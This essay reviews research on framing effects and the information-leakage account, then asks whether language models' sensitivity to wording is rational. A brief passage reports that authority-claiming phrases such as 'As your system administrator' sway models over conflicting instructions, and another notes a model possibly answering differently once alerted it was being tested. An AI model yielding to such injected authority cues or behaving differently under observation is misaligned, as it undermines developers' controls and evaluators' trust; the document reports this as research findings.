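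Medical experts are a harder case. Studies by McNeil and colleagues in the 1980s found that framing affected even physicians' choices between treatments. Leong and colleagues reply that the hypothetical cases in these studies gave too little detail for doctors to use much of what they knew. They add that an expert who knows the typical rate may still respond to the recommendation implied by the frame.

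Both answers are plausible, but together they make it hard to say how large an effect among experts would count against the account. A stricter test would establish in advance what the experts know and how much weight they should give the speaker's opinion.

### Speakers with no choice, and speakers with a motive

Experimenters can also make a speaker's wording less informative and test whether the framing effect shrinks. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) did this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. They used frames such as "a 90% chance of winning" and "a 10% chance of losing", the first of which might suggest that the listener should take the risk.

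Some scenarios reduced the speaker's apparent freedom to choose a frame, and others made the speaker and listener competitors instead of collaborators. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's choice did so only occasionally, mainly in within-subject designs, where the same person responds under different conditions.

Limiting the speaker's choice is the cleaner of the two tests. Suppose a hospital form requires every doctor to report death rates. A doctor using it will write "15% die" whether the treatment is better or worse than usual, so the patient can trust the figure but should infer nothing from the wording. If she still rates the treatment lower than she would have after reading "85% survive" on a form that required survival rates, she is responding to wording that carries no information. The weak results of this manipulation therefore count against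 the idea that listeners work out what each speaker's choice reveals case by case.

Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that competition prompts people to make inferences more readily than the speaker's control over the wording does. This seems plausible, because people are used to asking what a rival intends but rarely need to ask whether a speaker was free to say the opposite. If the speaker was not free, people would also have to notice an inference they had made without thinking, and then withdraw it. In within-subject designs, people respond to both a free speaker and a restricted one and can hardly miss the difference, which may be why the restriction worked better in those designs.

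Competition can also change what speakers do. Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which a Messenger chose a frame and a Guesser tried to infer the reference point. For the first 16 rounds, both scored a point when the Guesser was right. For the next 16, the Messenger scored only when the Guesser was wrong. Messengers chose frames that reflected the reference point while cooperating but stopped once they were competing, and Guessers stopped drawing different inferences from different frames.

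Messengers had good reason to become unpredictable, because one who always chose the misleading frame would be as easy to read as an honest one once the Guesser noticed the pattern. Every pair cooperated first and competed second, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the change. Still, the result suggests that listeners are often right to ignore a competitor's choice of frame.

The competition results support the leakage account a little less strongly than they appear to. A listener who distrusts a rival's figures has less reason to respond to them, however they are worded. The framing effect could therefore shrink because of general distrust, even if the listener has no view about why her rival chose one frame over the other.

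### Girls, boys and the order of a sentence

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a frame that has no positive or negative version. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "Boys are just as good as girls at math" both state that the two groups are equal. But the group named second is the standard of comparison, which suggests that the speaker considers that group better at math.

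In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys had done equally well in school maths tests, and then had to say which were naturally more skilled. Later, they copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not cite the sentences comparing girls and boys, 77% chose boys when girls were compared to boys, and 35% did when boys were compared to girls. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

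Holmes and colleagues also tested participants' skill at pragmatic inference, which is reasoning from a speaker's choice of words in a given situation. The questions described two invented peoples and journalists who believed stereotypes about them. In some questions, participants knew what a journalist believed and chose the sentence he would be more likely to write. In others, they read the sentence and inferred the belief. Participants who had picked the standard group as better at maths gave the expected answer 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. The link remained after controlling for reflective thinking and the ability to read other people's feelings and intentions. If framing effects came from careless reading, the participants who picked the standard group should have scored lower than the rest.

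People who cited the comparisons did no worse on this test, so they had probably not missed the implication. Holmes and colleagues think many of them noticed it and rejected it because it matched a stereotype. A later version compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom people have no such stereotype. In that version, people who cited the comparisons were swayed about as much as those who did not. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence for deliberate resistance is indirect.

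They also call it sensible to judge the groups differently according to their place in the sentence. A reader can sensibly infer that the writer takes boys as the standard, but it is much less clear that this is a good reason to think boys are naturally better, especially when the report describes equal scores among about seven million pupils. The writer may have chosen that wording because of a stereotype he has absorbed, which would do little to justify the reader's conclusion, so this effect may fail the double requirement. Participants also had to choose either girls or boys, so even a faint hint could decide the answer of someone who thought them equal, though participants could show their doubts in a separate confidence rating.

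### Association and the order of retrieval

Two rival explanations of attribute framing involve no reasoning about the speaker. Levin and colleagues proposed that a positive word brings pleasant associations to mind, which influence the judgement. Query theory, which Hardisty, Johnson and Weber applied to framing in 2010, attributes the effect to the order in which people retrieve evidence from memory. A shopper who reads "75% lean" first asks herself what is good about the beef, whereas if she reads "25% fat" she first asks what is bad. People usually find more evidence on the question they ask first, so she ends up with a better opinion of the beef when it is labelled "lean".

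Both theories easily explain why people rate the beef more highly when it is described as "lean". With an extra assumption, they can also explain the experiment in which students passed on their estimates. If "made 40%" gives a pleasant impression of the player, a student may guess that typical players are worse. Leong and colleagues concede this possibility. Any theory can explain the next step, since anyone might rate a player lower after learning that others are better.

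The results with the die and the cups are harder for these theories to explain, because people made similar inferences about colours and water levels that were neither good nor bad. Both versions of the sentence about girls and boys also contain the same words, so the pleasantness of the words cannot explain the difference. The order of retrieval might explain it, since the two versions name the groups in a different order, but query theory would also have to explain why the effect is larger in people who are better at inferring a speaker's beliefs.

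Leong and colleagues also think that neither theory can easily explain the results on expertise, because it is unclear why associations should depend on knowledge of basketball. But a pleasant association could count for less with someone who already knows that 60% is a poor record, because they have less need of a hint. The results for the medical treatment show that basketball fans do not resist framing in general, but they don't rule out this explanation.

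Neither simple association nor inference from the speaker's choice of words easily explains all of Ghasemi and colleagues' results. Competition between speaker and listener shrank the framing effect, which association does not predict, because "winning" is just as pleasant a word from a rival as from a friend. But limiting the speaker's choice of words often made little difference, which fits association better than inference.

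Association and inference may also work together. Someone who has mostly heard positive wording used for good things could come to like whatever people describe that way. This habit would usually move her judgement in the right direction, even if she never thought about why the speaker chose those words. Sher and McKenzie expect most of these inferences to be implicit, so their account is compatible with such a habit. But the habit would persist when a speaker had no choice of words, and would then mislead her. An experimenter who wants to distinguish the habit from a more flexible inference has to change what the wording reveals in a particular situation and check whether people's responses change with it.

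## Implicature, literal meaning and the disease problem

When McKenzie and Nelson told people that a glass was "half empty", 80% inferred that it had been full before, compared with 50% of those told that it was "half full". This extra information could be part of what the words mean, something the speaker means by using them, or a clue the speaker gives unintentionally. These possibilities are easy to confuse in the glass example, but they lead to different conclusions about the disease problem, in which people are told either that 200 of 600 people "will be saved" or that 400 "will die".

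### Meaning something and giving something away

The literal meaning of a sentence comes from its words and grammar, and stays the same whoever says it. If two frames differ in literal meaning, they do not describe the same facts. A person who responds to them differently has not shown a framing effect, so the leakage account is not needed to explain why the response could be rational.

An implicature is something a speaker means and expects to be understood, beyond what the words literally say. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home". Since the reviewer could have written that she sang it, readers gather that she sang it badly, as he intends. He could cancel the implicature by adding that the performance was lovely, which would make the review odd but not contradictory.

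A speaker can also leak information without intending to. Suppose a woman says "half empty" because she has just watched someone drink from the glass. If she adds that she means nothing by the phrase, she cancels any implicature, but her listener can still take her wording as a sign of what she saw. He should give up that inference only if he learns something that undermines it, for example that the glass was empty a minute ago.

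The same remark can both imply a speaker's attitude and leak it. A doctor who dislikes a treatment may say "15% die" to let his patient know, or his dislike may lead him to say it out of habit. His words are evidence of his attitude either way, so Sher and McKenzie's argument does not require showing that he intended to convey it.

### Is the reference point part of the meaning?

Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether information about a reference point belongs to the meaning of a sentence or to the way people use it. One of her tests is whether a speaker can deny the information without contradiction. "The player missed 40% of his shots but that was a pretty low proportion" makes sense, whereas "The player missed 40% of his shots but he made 70% of them" is contradictory. If "missed 40%" literally meant that he had missed more than usual, the first sentence would be contradictory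 too. By the same test, "half empty" does not literally mean "emptier than before", because an empty glass can become half empty when someone pours water into it.

Fisher also considers whether the sentence contains a hidden comparison. "John is tall" often means that he is tall for some group, such as basketball players. Even if "missed 40%" also invites comparison with a group, that would not explain why listeners take 40% to be high for that group rather than low.

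The sentence also doesn't seem to presuppose the reference point, the way "Federico regrets missing the shot" presupposes that he missed. A presupposition remains when the sentence is turned into a question, so "Does Federico regret missing the shot?" still presupposes a miss. But "Did the player miss 40% of his shots?" doesn't presuppose that he missed a lot.

Context can make the implied information more explicit. Someone who asks how Federico shot last season might hear that he missed 40% of his shots. If most players miss more, that answer is misleading but not false. If the question is instead why the coach benched him, the same answer comes close to stating that 40% is a lot.

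Fisher concludes that the two frames have equivalent literal meanings and that the reference point comes from how they are used. She suspects the reference point is an implicature of the kind in Grice's review, where the way something is expressed conveys the message, but does not argue for this in detail. Sher and McKenzie leave the question open.

### Whether "saved" is the opposite of "die"

"200 people will be saved" is a harder case than "half empty", because critics have found ways its literal meaning may differ from that of "400 people will die". One concerns the verb "saved", since someone the programme does not save might still live, for instance by never catching the disease. So if Programme A saves 200 people, more than 200 could survive, but if 400 die under Programme C, at most 200 can.

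In her doctoral thesis, *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, Fisher (2020) reports two experiments, run with Nat Hansen and Kathryn Francis, that tested whether this gap causes the effect. The experiments replaced "be saved" with "live", which leaves no possibility other than living or dying. The first also included "survive".

| Wording | Chose the sure programme, first experiment | Chose the sure programme, second experiment |
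|---|---|---|
| "be saved" | 84% | 70% |
| "survive" | 77% | not included |
| "live" | 66% | 79% |
| "die" | 41% | 50% |

In the first experiment, "live" seemed to produce a smaller framing effect than "be saved", but in the second it produced a larger one. Across both experiments, 77% chose the sure programme when they read "be saved", 73% when it was "live" and 46% when it was "die". The samples were modest, at 242 and 196 people after exclusions, but the results give little reason to think that the difference in meaning between "saved" and "die" explains much of the framing effect.

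### "At least 200 will be saved"

Another possible difference is in how readers interpret the number. If a word game lets through anyone who finds 200 words, "200" means at least 200, since a player who finds 300 also goes through. But "the record holder found 200 words in two minutes" is naturally read as exactly 200. Linguists disagree about which of these is the literal meaning of a number and which depends on context.

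David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read the disease problem as saying that at least 200 people will be saved under Programme A, and that at least 400 will die under Programme C. Tversky and Kahneman told respondents to assume the estimates were exact scientific ones, but Fisher doubts that this was enough to prevent such a reading.

The "at least" reading changes how many survivors a reader expects from each sure programme. If she expects Programme A to save, on average, e more people than the stated minimum, she expects 200 + e survivors. If she instead reads about Programme C and expects f deaths beyond the stated minimum, she expects 200 − f survivors. The gamble still saves 200 people on average in both versions if she takes its probabilities as stated, because "at least 600" out of 600 can only mean all of them.

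If she thinks A is equally likely to save 200 or 300 people, she expects 250 survivors, more than the gamble's 200. If she thinks C is equally likely to kill 400 or 500, she expects 150 survivors, fewer than the gamble's 200. If she wants as many survivors as possible on average, she should choose A in one version and D in the other, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did. The proof that these answers are inconsistent doesn't apply to her, because on her reading A and C have different outcomes.

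The "at least" reading less easily explains why a cautious reader would choose the gamble over Programme C. Suppose, for illustration, that she values n survivors at √n, so each extra survivor counts for less. The gamble is then worth (1/3) × √600, or about 8.2, the same as about 67 certain survivors. She would choose it only if she thought C would kill more than 533 people, though the stated figure is 400. The "at least" reading therefore explains the reversal most easily in people who are roughly neutral about risk.

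Mandel tested the reading directly by adding "exactly" or "at least" to the sure options. In one of his experiments, which Fisher describes, each participant received only one version of a story about 600 people stranded in a war zone.

| Number in the sure option | Chose it when it said "saved" | Chose it when it said "die" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
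| No addition | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| "at least" | 92% | 33% | 59 |

The large gap with "at least" is no surprise, because those two options really differ. With "exactly", the gap was no longer statistically significant, but it was still half the size of the gap when neither phrase was added, so the experiment does not show that "exactly" removed the effect completely. In another experiment, the same people answered both versions of the disease problem. With "exactly", 73% chose the same programme both times, while with "at least", 68% switched in the usual direction.

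Simmons and Nelson reported contrary findings in 2013, although Mandel objected to their methods. In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained participants to treat the numbers as exact, and tested their understanding before and after they made their choices. In the first experiment, the 41 of 81 participants who answered every test question correctly still showed a framing effect. In the second, which closely followed Mandel's "exactly" condition, the 154 of 291 who passed did too.

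So people seem able to show the effect without reading the numbers as minimums. Fisher still thinks the "at least" reading contributes to it, since nearly half of Chick and colleagues' participants failed the tests despite careful instruction. That is plausible for ordinary experiments, which give no such instruction. However, the tests also asked about the gamble's probabilities, so some participants who failed may have read the sure option correctly.

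McKenzie and colleagues further object that framing effects also occur when the outcomes are sums of money, where the reading seems far-fetched. Someone offered a sure $500 has little reason to think that it might turn out to be $700.

### Saying what happens to everyone

The descriptions of the sure programmes are also incomplete. Programme A accounts for only 200 of the 600 people and Programme C for only 400, while the gambles account for all 600. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he completed the descriptions, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

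Mandel found much the same. With the usual incomplete descriptions, 68% chose the sure option when it was worded with "saved" and 20% when it was worded with "die". With complete descriptions, the figures were 59% and 50%. He also asked people how they had read the numbers. Of those who saw an incomplete sure option, 64% said "at least", while 62% of those who saw a complete one said "exactly". But he asked only after they had chosen, and Chick and colleagues point out that people may have picked a reading to justify their choice.

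Completing the description specifies how many people live, but it also puts the good and bad outcomes side by side, so the sure option no longer looks purely like a gain or a loss. Prospect theory could therefore also explain why the effect shrinks, as could a theory based on pleasant and unpleasant words. Kühberger's result shows that the effect depends on a one-sided description of the outcome, but it doesn't show that readers took that description to mean something different.

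Chick and colleagues favour another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people compare options using the roughest version of the numbers that distinguishes them. In the "saved" version, the sure programme saves some people and the gamble might save none, so people choose the sure programme. In the "die" version, some people die under the sure programme and none might die under the gamble, so people choose the gamble. The theory predicts that the framing effect depends on mentioning the possibility of "none". Chick and colleagues found that the effect was largest when the gamble's description included only that possibility, and disappeared when it included only the possibility that all 600 would be saved (or, in the "die" version, that all 600 would die).

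The number in the sure option was equally incomplete in both cases, so reading it as a minimum can't by itself explain the difference. Fisher replies that readers may treat the probabilities as minimums too, though most of Mandel's participants said they had taken the probabilities as exact. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, it explains the answers but does little to justify them, because people are setting aside figures that would show that the two versions match.

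Bart Geurts gives another argument for treating the versions differently. He reasons that if two sentences are synonyms, swapping one for the other within a longer sentence shouldn't change its meaning. But adding "it's good that" before the "saved" sentence and the "die" sentence produces two claims that seem almost to contradict each other, so the original sentences are not synonyms.

This is limited evidence, because two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances without being interchangeable after "it's good that". The phrase probably leads readers to compare the first outcome with no one being saved and the second with fewer people dying. That would explain why the first sentence sounds decent and the second monstrous, but a difference in tone is no reason to prefer a gamble. McKenzie and colleagues likewise doubt that a difference in meaning matters to a rational choice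 unless it also gives the chooser different information.

### One frame for two programmes

Even if the two versions have the same literal meaning, the speaker's choice between them could still leak information. But the leakage account is harder to apply here than to a single treatment, because each version describes both programmes in positive terms or both in negative terms. If "saved" reveals approval, it seems to reveal as much approval of the gamble as of the sure programme.

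The usual answers are hard to defend by arguing that readers infer a reference point from the wording. The story already says that the disease is expected to kill 600 people, so readers have less need to infer one. To defend the usual answers, someone would have to identify a fact that makes speakers more likely to use "saved" for both programmes and also gives listeners a reason to choose the sure one.

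One candidate is that the speaker prefers the sure programme. Sher and McKenzie looked for signs of this in preliminary experiments. In one, they gave participants complete descriptions of both programmes and told them which one to persuade a listener to choose. Participants then chose whether to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. They chose "saved" more often when arguing for the sure programme than when arguing for the gamble.

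Sher and McKenzie call this test heavy-handed, since people told to persuade may imagine how listeners will react and choose their words accordingly. The test may also be circular. If listeners respond to "saved" for a bad reason, a shrewd persuader will still use it. Listeners could then infer what he wants from the word, but that wouldn't give them a good reason to go along with him.

Their other experiment was closer to ordinary conversation. Participants read complete descriptions, said which programme they preferred and how strongly, and then described the programmes to a committee that would choose between them. For each outcome, they filled in the number and circled "be saved" or "die". Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Those who preferred the sure programme more strongly were also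 more likely to use "saved".

Given these figures, a committee that initially thought the speaker equally likely to prefer either programme should raise its probability that he prefers the sure one from 0.5 to 81/(81 + 48), or about 0.63, if he describes that programme as saving lives. If he describes it in terms of deaths, the committee should lower the probability from 0.5 to 19/(19 + 52), or about 0.27. A committee that trusted his judgement would then have some reason to lean towards the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second, which is the direction of the usual framing effect.

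But whichever programme they preferred, the speakers tended to describe the gamble's good outcome as people being saved and its bad outcome as people dying, whereas the standard disease problem describes both outcomes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Sher and McKenzie warn that the information in such a joint frame need not be the sum of what each description would leak separately. A speaker who uses "saved" throughout might be revealing a preference for the sure programme or keeping the wording consistent.

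It is also unclear how much the speaker's preference should matter. In the disease problem, the listener already knows the stated outcomes and probabilities, so his preference may reveal only how he feels about risk. If so, she would have good reason to follow it if she wanted to defer to his values, but not if she had to decide by her own.

Sher and McKenzie offered these experiments to encourage further research, not as proof. Seventeen years later, in 2025, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues wrote that the relevance of information leakage to risky-choice problems "is not well-established". Their main defence of people's answers to the disease problem is instead that someone torn between two values may have no settled preference for either programme.

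The evidence from cups, ground beef and basketball players therefore doesn't automatically apply to the disease problem, even though both kinds of experiment are called framing. This matters for language models because researchers so often test them with the disease problem. A model that switches programmes may be reading "200" as a minimum or inferring what the speaker prefers, but the evidence from attribute framing doesn't show that it is doing either.

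## The argument applied to language models, premise by premise

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that her doctor has offered her a new treatment and that 15% of patients die within five years. She asks whether to have the treatment, and the chatbot tells her to look into the alternatives first. If she had written that 85% of patients survive at least five years, it would have told her to go ahead. The medical facts are the same in both messages, so the different answers might suggest that the chatbot has no consistent view of the treatment.

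The information-leakage account resists this conclusion when the listener is a person. Extending it to a language model takes five premises:

1. In human writing, the choice of frame varies with reference points and attitudes.
2. Training teaches a language model this regularity.
3. A prompt is an utterance by someone who chose its wording.
4. What the wording reveals bears on the question asked.
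5. The model's answer shifts in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that this evidence warrants.

If all five hold, the shift does not show that the model's preferences are incoherent.

Sher and McKenzie argue for the first premise in the case of attribute framing, and the fourth is adapted from the double requirement that McKenzie and colleagues set for human listeners. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, which these psychologists need not accept, since they were writing about people. The argument removes only one piece of evidence against the model, whose preferences could still be incoherent in ways that show up elsewhere. If a premise failed, that would not prove the preferences incoherent, since there might be some other defence of them.

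### How people word what they know

The evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which people described dice, cups and imaginary research teams. Models learn from web pages, books and articles, where self-interest and convention also influence the wording. A drug company will prefer "85% survive" however well the older drugs do, and researchers in one branch of medicine may report deaths simply because their colleagues do. If these influences determined every choice of frame, a model could learn nothing about the treatment from the wording.

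They probably don't settle every choice. For a wording to carry information, Bayes' rule only requires that writers use it somewhat more often in some circumstances than in others, and people give away information without trying to. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, note that speakers' descriptions sometimes refer inappropriately to things only the speaker knows. McKenzie and colleagues point to leakage in other choices between equivalent wordings, such as active and passive sentences, or "6" and "half a dozen".

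For the treatment prompt, suppose patients write "die" 40% of the time when the new treatment is worse than the standard one, and 20% of the time when it is better. I invented these figures for illustration. The first premise is true of these patients, even though most of them write "survive" in both cases.

The premise has good support only for attribute framing. Defending a model that switches programmes in the disease problem therefore requires a different argument or new evidence about speakers.

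### Learning the pattern or copying the reaction

If people tend to write "15% die" about treatments that do worse than usual, they will also tend to mention better alternatives soon afterwards. Learning this pattern helps a model predict the text, so training favours it.

But the same text also contains the replies of people who read "15% die". A model could learn from their wary reactions to give wary answers, without inferring anything about how the treatment compares with others. If the human reaction is a bias, the model would have copied it, which is roughly what Talboy and Fuller suspected.

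Models can also answer a familiar puzzle from memory. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when the prompt was changed so that the mother died instead. This shows how a well-known question can trigger a stock answer, but it doesn't show that models cannot reason, since people make similar slips.

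*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a framing experiment that suggests something similar. In it, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B chose between a sure option and a gamble. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model almost always took the sure option under either frame. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time under the gain frame and 37.5% under the loss frame. That gap of 62 percentage points grew to 79 in an invented scenario unrelated to medicine, so the model was not just repeating an answer to the disease problem.

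The leakage account predicts the opposite. A person who learns that she is in a framing experiment has reason to think that the experimenter assigned the wording, so she should stop reading anything into it. This model responded to the wording only when the prompt named the experiment, so it appears to have been reproducing the textbook result. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and one fixed scenario of each type. The study also could not rule out that naming the experiment changed the answers by alerting the model that it was being tested. Without the name, the model chose the sure option so often that a small framing effect would have been hard to detect.

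Grzankowski and colleagues answer a broader version of the imitation objection, that training explains what models do and leaves nothing for mental abilities to explain. They argue that this objection succeeds only if the training explanation is both incompatible with the mental one and better than it. "It only predicts the next word" is often compatible with a mental explanation. A model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may have learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict the next word. Similarly, working out what a writer thinks of a treatment may help a model predict her next sentence.

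They also complain that explanations based on training are uninformative because they fit anything a model does. This complaint has less force here. A model that only copies wary reactions should be wary of "15% die" even when the writer had no choice of words, and it may not infer what the phrase suggests about the standard treatment. A model that draws inferences from the writer's choice of words should differ on both counts. Both models would give the patient the same advice, so the treatment prompt alone can't distinguish them, and copying is the simpler explanation. The second premise therefore needs separate evidence that a model connects the wording with the writer's circumstances.

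A defender could reply that the model doesn't need to infer anything. A person can be right to distrust "15% die" out of habit, and a copied habit could serve a model just as well. I think this is correct, but it makes the argument depend more on the fifth premise, because a model that copies human reactions also copies how strong they are, whether or not people react by the right amount.

### Prompts that no one worded for the occasion

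The patient chose her own words, or repeated her doctor's, in which case they may tell the chatbot more about his opinion than hers. Many prompts have no such author. In a framing test from *CBEval* (2024), the prompt asks a model which of two stocks it would invest in if stock B "makes a profit 70% of the time" or, in the other version, "makes a loss 30% of the time". No one looked into stock B and decided that its losses were worth mentioning. (The two versions are not quite equivalent either, because a stock can also break even.)

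A similar problem arises for people in experiments, and the usual reply is that they bring habits from ordinary conversation, where speakers do choose their words. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) makes this reply more precise by distinguishing errors, which depart from a model of correct judgment in a laboratory task, from mistakes, which are wrong judgments about the real world. An error implies a mistake only if the process behind it also produces wrong judgments in real life, and demonstrating the error doesn't show whether it does.

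McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same dimensions on the page. One looks longer and narrower because it seems to stretch into the distance. The visual system misjudges the flat drawing because it uses cues that are usually accurate for solid tables.

By analogy, a chatbot that rates stock B lower after reading "loss" may have made an error, even though the same sensitivity to wording is useful when patients choose their own words. McKenzie and colleagues go further in the case of people and deny that typical framing effects are errors.

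Funder's distinction helps people because ordinary conversation is their real world, but it can count against a model that works in other conditions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank treatments, and software writes the prompts from two databases, one of which records deaths and the other survivors. The model ranks the treatments from the first database lower. Whoever designed that database may have had good reasons to record deaths, but those reasons apply equally to every treatment in it. The model's real work is answering these automated prompts, so its response is a mistake, and one that may harm patients.

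Often a model can't tell whether anyone chose the wording. It should then give the wording less weight, but not ignore it. Suppose the invented figures for patients hold, but patients write only half of all prompts. The rest are automated and use "die" half the time, however good the treatment is. "Die" would then appear in 45% of prompts about worse treatments (the average of 40% and 50%) and in 35% of prompts about better ones. A model that initially gave the new treatment a 50% chance of being worse should raise that to 45/(45 + 35), or about 56%, on seeing "die".

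| Share of prompts that patients wrote | Probability that the new treatment is worse, after "die" | After "survive" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 43% | 24 |
| Half | 56% | 46% | 10 |
| One in ten | 51% | 49% | 2 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model that shifts by the same amount in all four settings can be right in at most one of them.

Ignoring wording everywhere would not be safe. McKenzie and colleagues mention a man who lost his sight at age three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. The drawing of the tables doesn't fool him, but only because his visual system never learned to use the cues that help other people see depth. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites a finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are largely insensitive to gain-loss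 framing. That may be harmless in the disease problem, but a model equally insensitive to how a patient described her treatment might miss something a good doctor would notice.

### Whether a model can be a listener

The words "speaker" and "listener" come from the study of human conversation, and it is not obvious that a language model can take either role. In Paul Grice's theory, a listener works out an implicature by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with her. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent", because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that Gricean tests of models presuppose a human kind of rationality and a concern with truth, whereas models produce text according to its probability.

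Gvoždiak describes Reto Gubelmann's opposing view that words get their meaning from the norms of a community of speakers, and that these norms leave traces in the training data that a model can in principle learn. If so, a model could respond properly to what people convey without having intentions like theirs.

Much of this dispute concerns models as speakers, for example whether they can really assert anything. But in the treatment prompt the speaker is the patient, who has ordinary human intentions. The model only has to respond appropriately to the evidence in her words. Those words can leak information without her intending it, so the model need not recognise an intention, and the argument does not need most of Grice's theory.

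Gvoždiak prefers a probabilistic theory called the Rational Speech Act framework. It begins with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the intended meaning without too much effort. A second listener then infers the meaning by combining how probable each meaning was beforehand with how likely the speaker was to choose those words for it. This last step uses Bayes' rule, as in the calculation about the patient and her treatment. The framework may not describe what actual models do. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compared a model's preferences among wordings with the framework's predictions and found no clear match.

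It still matters whether the writer is cooperative. Suppose a salesman asks the chatbot to assess a drug that "85% of patients survive", hoping for praise he can quote. If the chatbot treats his wording as it would a patient's, it draws the conclusion he wanted. People become more careful when a speaker's interests conflict with theirs, and Leong (2018) warns that policies based on framing may fail for this reason. So the third premise needs to be qualified, because a reasonable model has to allow for the possibility that the writer chose the words to mislead.

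### Advising a patient and choosing for oneself

When the patient writes "15% die", she may know that the treatment compares badly with others, or she may just be frightened. Her fear is not evidence about the treatment. If she asked only whether the treatment works better than the standard one, her fear would be irrelevant, and the fourth premise would fail for what her words reveal about her fear.

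But she asked whether she should have the treatment, and that depends partly on what she wants. An adviser who notices her reluctance has reason to ask about it and to explain the alternatives. Her reluctance doesn't justify a lower estimate of the survival rate, and a good adviser wouldn't simply agree with whatever she seemed to feel. The fourth premise can therefore support some changes in the chatbot's advice, but not all.

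When a model chooses for itself, there is no user whose wishes the wording could reveal. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, each model read a scenario, could open a limited number of the seven information cards, and then chose between a safe option and a gamble. The wording could help only as evidence about the options, and it should have added less when the cards supplied more facts.

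The gap between frames shrank in most models when they could read cards. In a balanced comparison, though, it fell to within 10 percentage points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Part of the shrinkage may have come from the cards pushing models towards the safe option, whatever the wording. The cards may have left out some fact that the wording suggested, but someone defending these models would have to say what it was.

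An agent that acts for a user falls between these cases. If the patient lets a model decide whether to book the treatment, the model makes the choice, but which choice is good still depends partly on what she wants. Because what matters is whose interests determine which choice is good, the wording can matter for the same reason as when she asks for advice.

A related experiment shows why it can be useful for models to respond to how people ask. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to summarise the benefits of renewable energy only in bullet points and to do so in a single paragraph. The models usually tried to satisfy both. When a short phrase claiming authority or urgency came before the second instruction, they shifted towards following that one. Geng and colleagues say that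 this is not necessarily a flaw, since people respond to such cues too, but that it becomes a problem when the cues override developers' intended controls.

The cues do bear on the model's task, since it helps to know which of a user's two conflicting instructions is urgent. But they are not frames, because "As your system administrator" adds a claim to the instruction, while "85% survive" and "15% die" state the same fact.

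The correct answers to some questions don't depend on anything the wording reveals about the speaker. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models simple numerical comparisons whose correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording pushed their answers in a particular direction. The numbers alone determine the correct answer, so at least some of these models' sensitivity to wording is not a sensible use of evidence. This is a reason to suspect their treatment advice as well.

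### Why the right direction is not enough

If "15% die" is evidence that a treatment is worse than usual, a chatbot should rate the treatment lower after reading that phrase. But a chatbot would also rate it lower if it had only learned to associate "die" with bad things, or to copy people's wary replies. The lower rating is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

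It also doesn't show that the whole shift is justified. With the invented figures, and patients writing every prompt, the chatbot's probability that the new treatment is worse should be 67% after "die" and 43% after "survive". If it was 95% after "die" and 5% after "survive", the evidence would justify only 24 of the 90 percentage points between them.

The stock prompt in *CBEval* produced a more extreme case. *CBEval* varied the stated frequency of stock B's losses to find the point at which a model would treat a low frequency as good news. At every frequency above zero, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, preferred stock A, about which the prompt gave no information. Even if the word "loss" suggests that B loses more often than is typical, a low frequency could favour A only if stocks typically lose even more rarely, which is unreasonable to believe. The prompt doesn't mention the size of the losses,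 so a rare one could be ruinous, but the model would need some reason to expect that.

No one can calculate how much a real patient's wording should change a model's answer, but rough limits are possible. If the patient mentions that the standard treatment also has an 85% survival rate, her choice of "die" can't suggest that the new treatment's rate is lower.

Even an excessive shift doesn't have to come from incoherent preferences. A chatbot might consistently recommend whichever treatment it estimates will give the patient the best chance of living, but infer far too much from the word "die". Its beliefs would then be at fault. That explanation would fail if the chatbot's estimates for both treatments and its account of what the patient wanted stayed the same under either wording, but its advice reversed.

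## Whether language models infer a speaker's views from wording

The second premise is that training teaches a model how speakers' circumstances and attitudes affect their choice of frame. It needs evidence from tasks in which a model must infer something about a speaker from her words. Researchers have run several such tasks since 2024, and many draw on the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, the probabilistic theory that Gvoždiak prefers to Grice's.

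### The Rational Speech Act model

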